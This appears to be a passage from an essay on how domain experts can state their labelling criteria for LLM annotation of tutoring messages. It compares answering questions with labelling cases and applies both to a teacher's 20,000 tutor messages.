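The tutoring experts' ratings suggest that questions and cases help with different problems. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave labelling an average of 7 and questions 5.5 for letting them express what they already knew about the differences between labels. For helping them notice differences they hadn't considered, the ratings were the other way round. They also found answering questions much harder work than labelling (7 compared with 3.5). Two people's ratings can't establish much, but the pattern makes sense, because experts can draw on tacit knowledge when they label, and a good question can raise a case they hadn't considered.

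The experts slightly favoured the method that worked less well. When asked whether the resulting codebook would help an LLM label new utterances accurately, they rated questions 7 and labelling 6.5. The question that made them think hardest may have seemed the most useful for that reason.

Cases chosen by someone else can also make people think of new possibilities. *PolicyCraft* (2024), which describes a tool for writing community rules, cites research showing that people usually agree with general rules for online moderation but are often frustrated when moderators apply them to situations nobody had considered. *Botender* (2025) introduces a tool that invents such situations so that a community can argue about how its chatbot should respond before one occurs. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes an educational chatbot project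 in which experts found similar disagreements by comparing their own view of the chatbot's replies with the scores an LLM gave using their criteria.

The teacher with 20,000 messages from tutors could use both methods, and the order used in the tutoring study is sensible. She could first answer questions about where hints end and encouragement or explanation begins, then label 60 messages on which several LLMs disagree and write a reason for each label. Some of her reasons will probably contradict her earlier answers or add distinctions they left out, such as the one she makes between uses of "You're close".

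Neither method would correct her belief that a question is never a hint, since she would state it when asked for her rules and also give it as a reason for her labels. A test like the one He and colleagues ran wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because it uses the experts' own labels as the correct answers.
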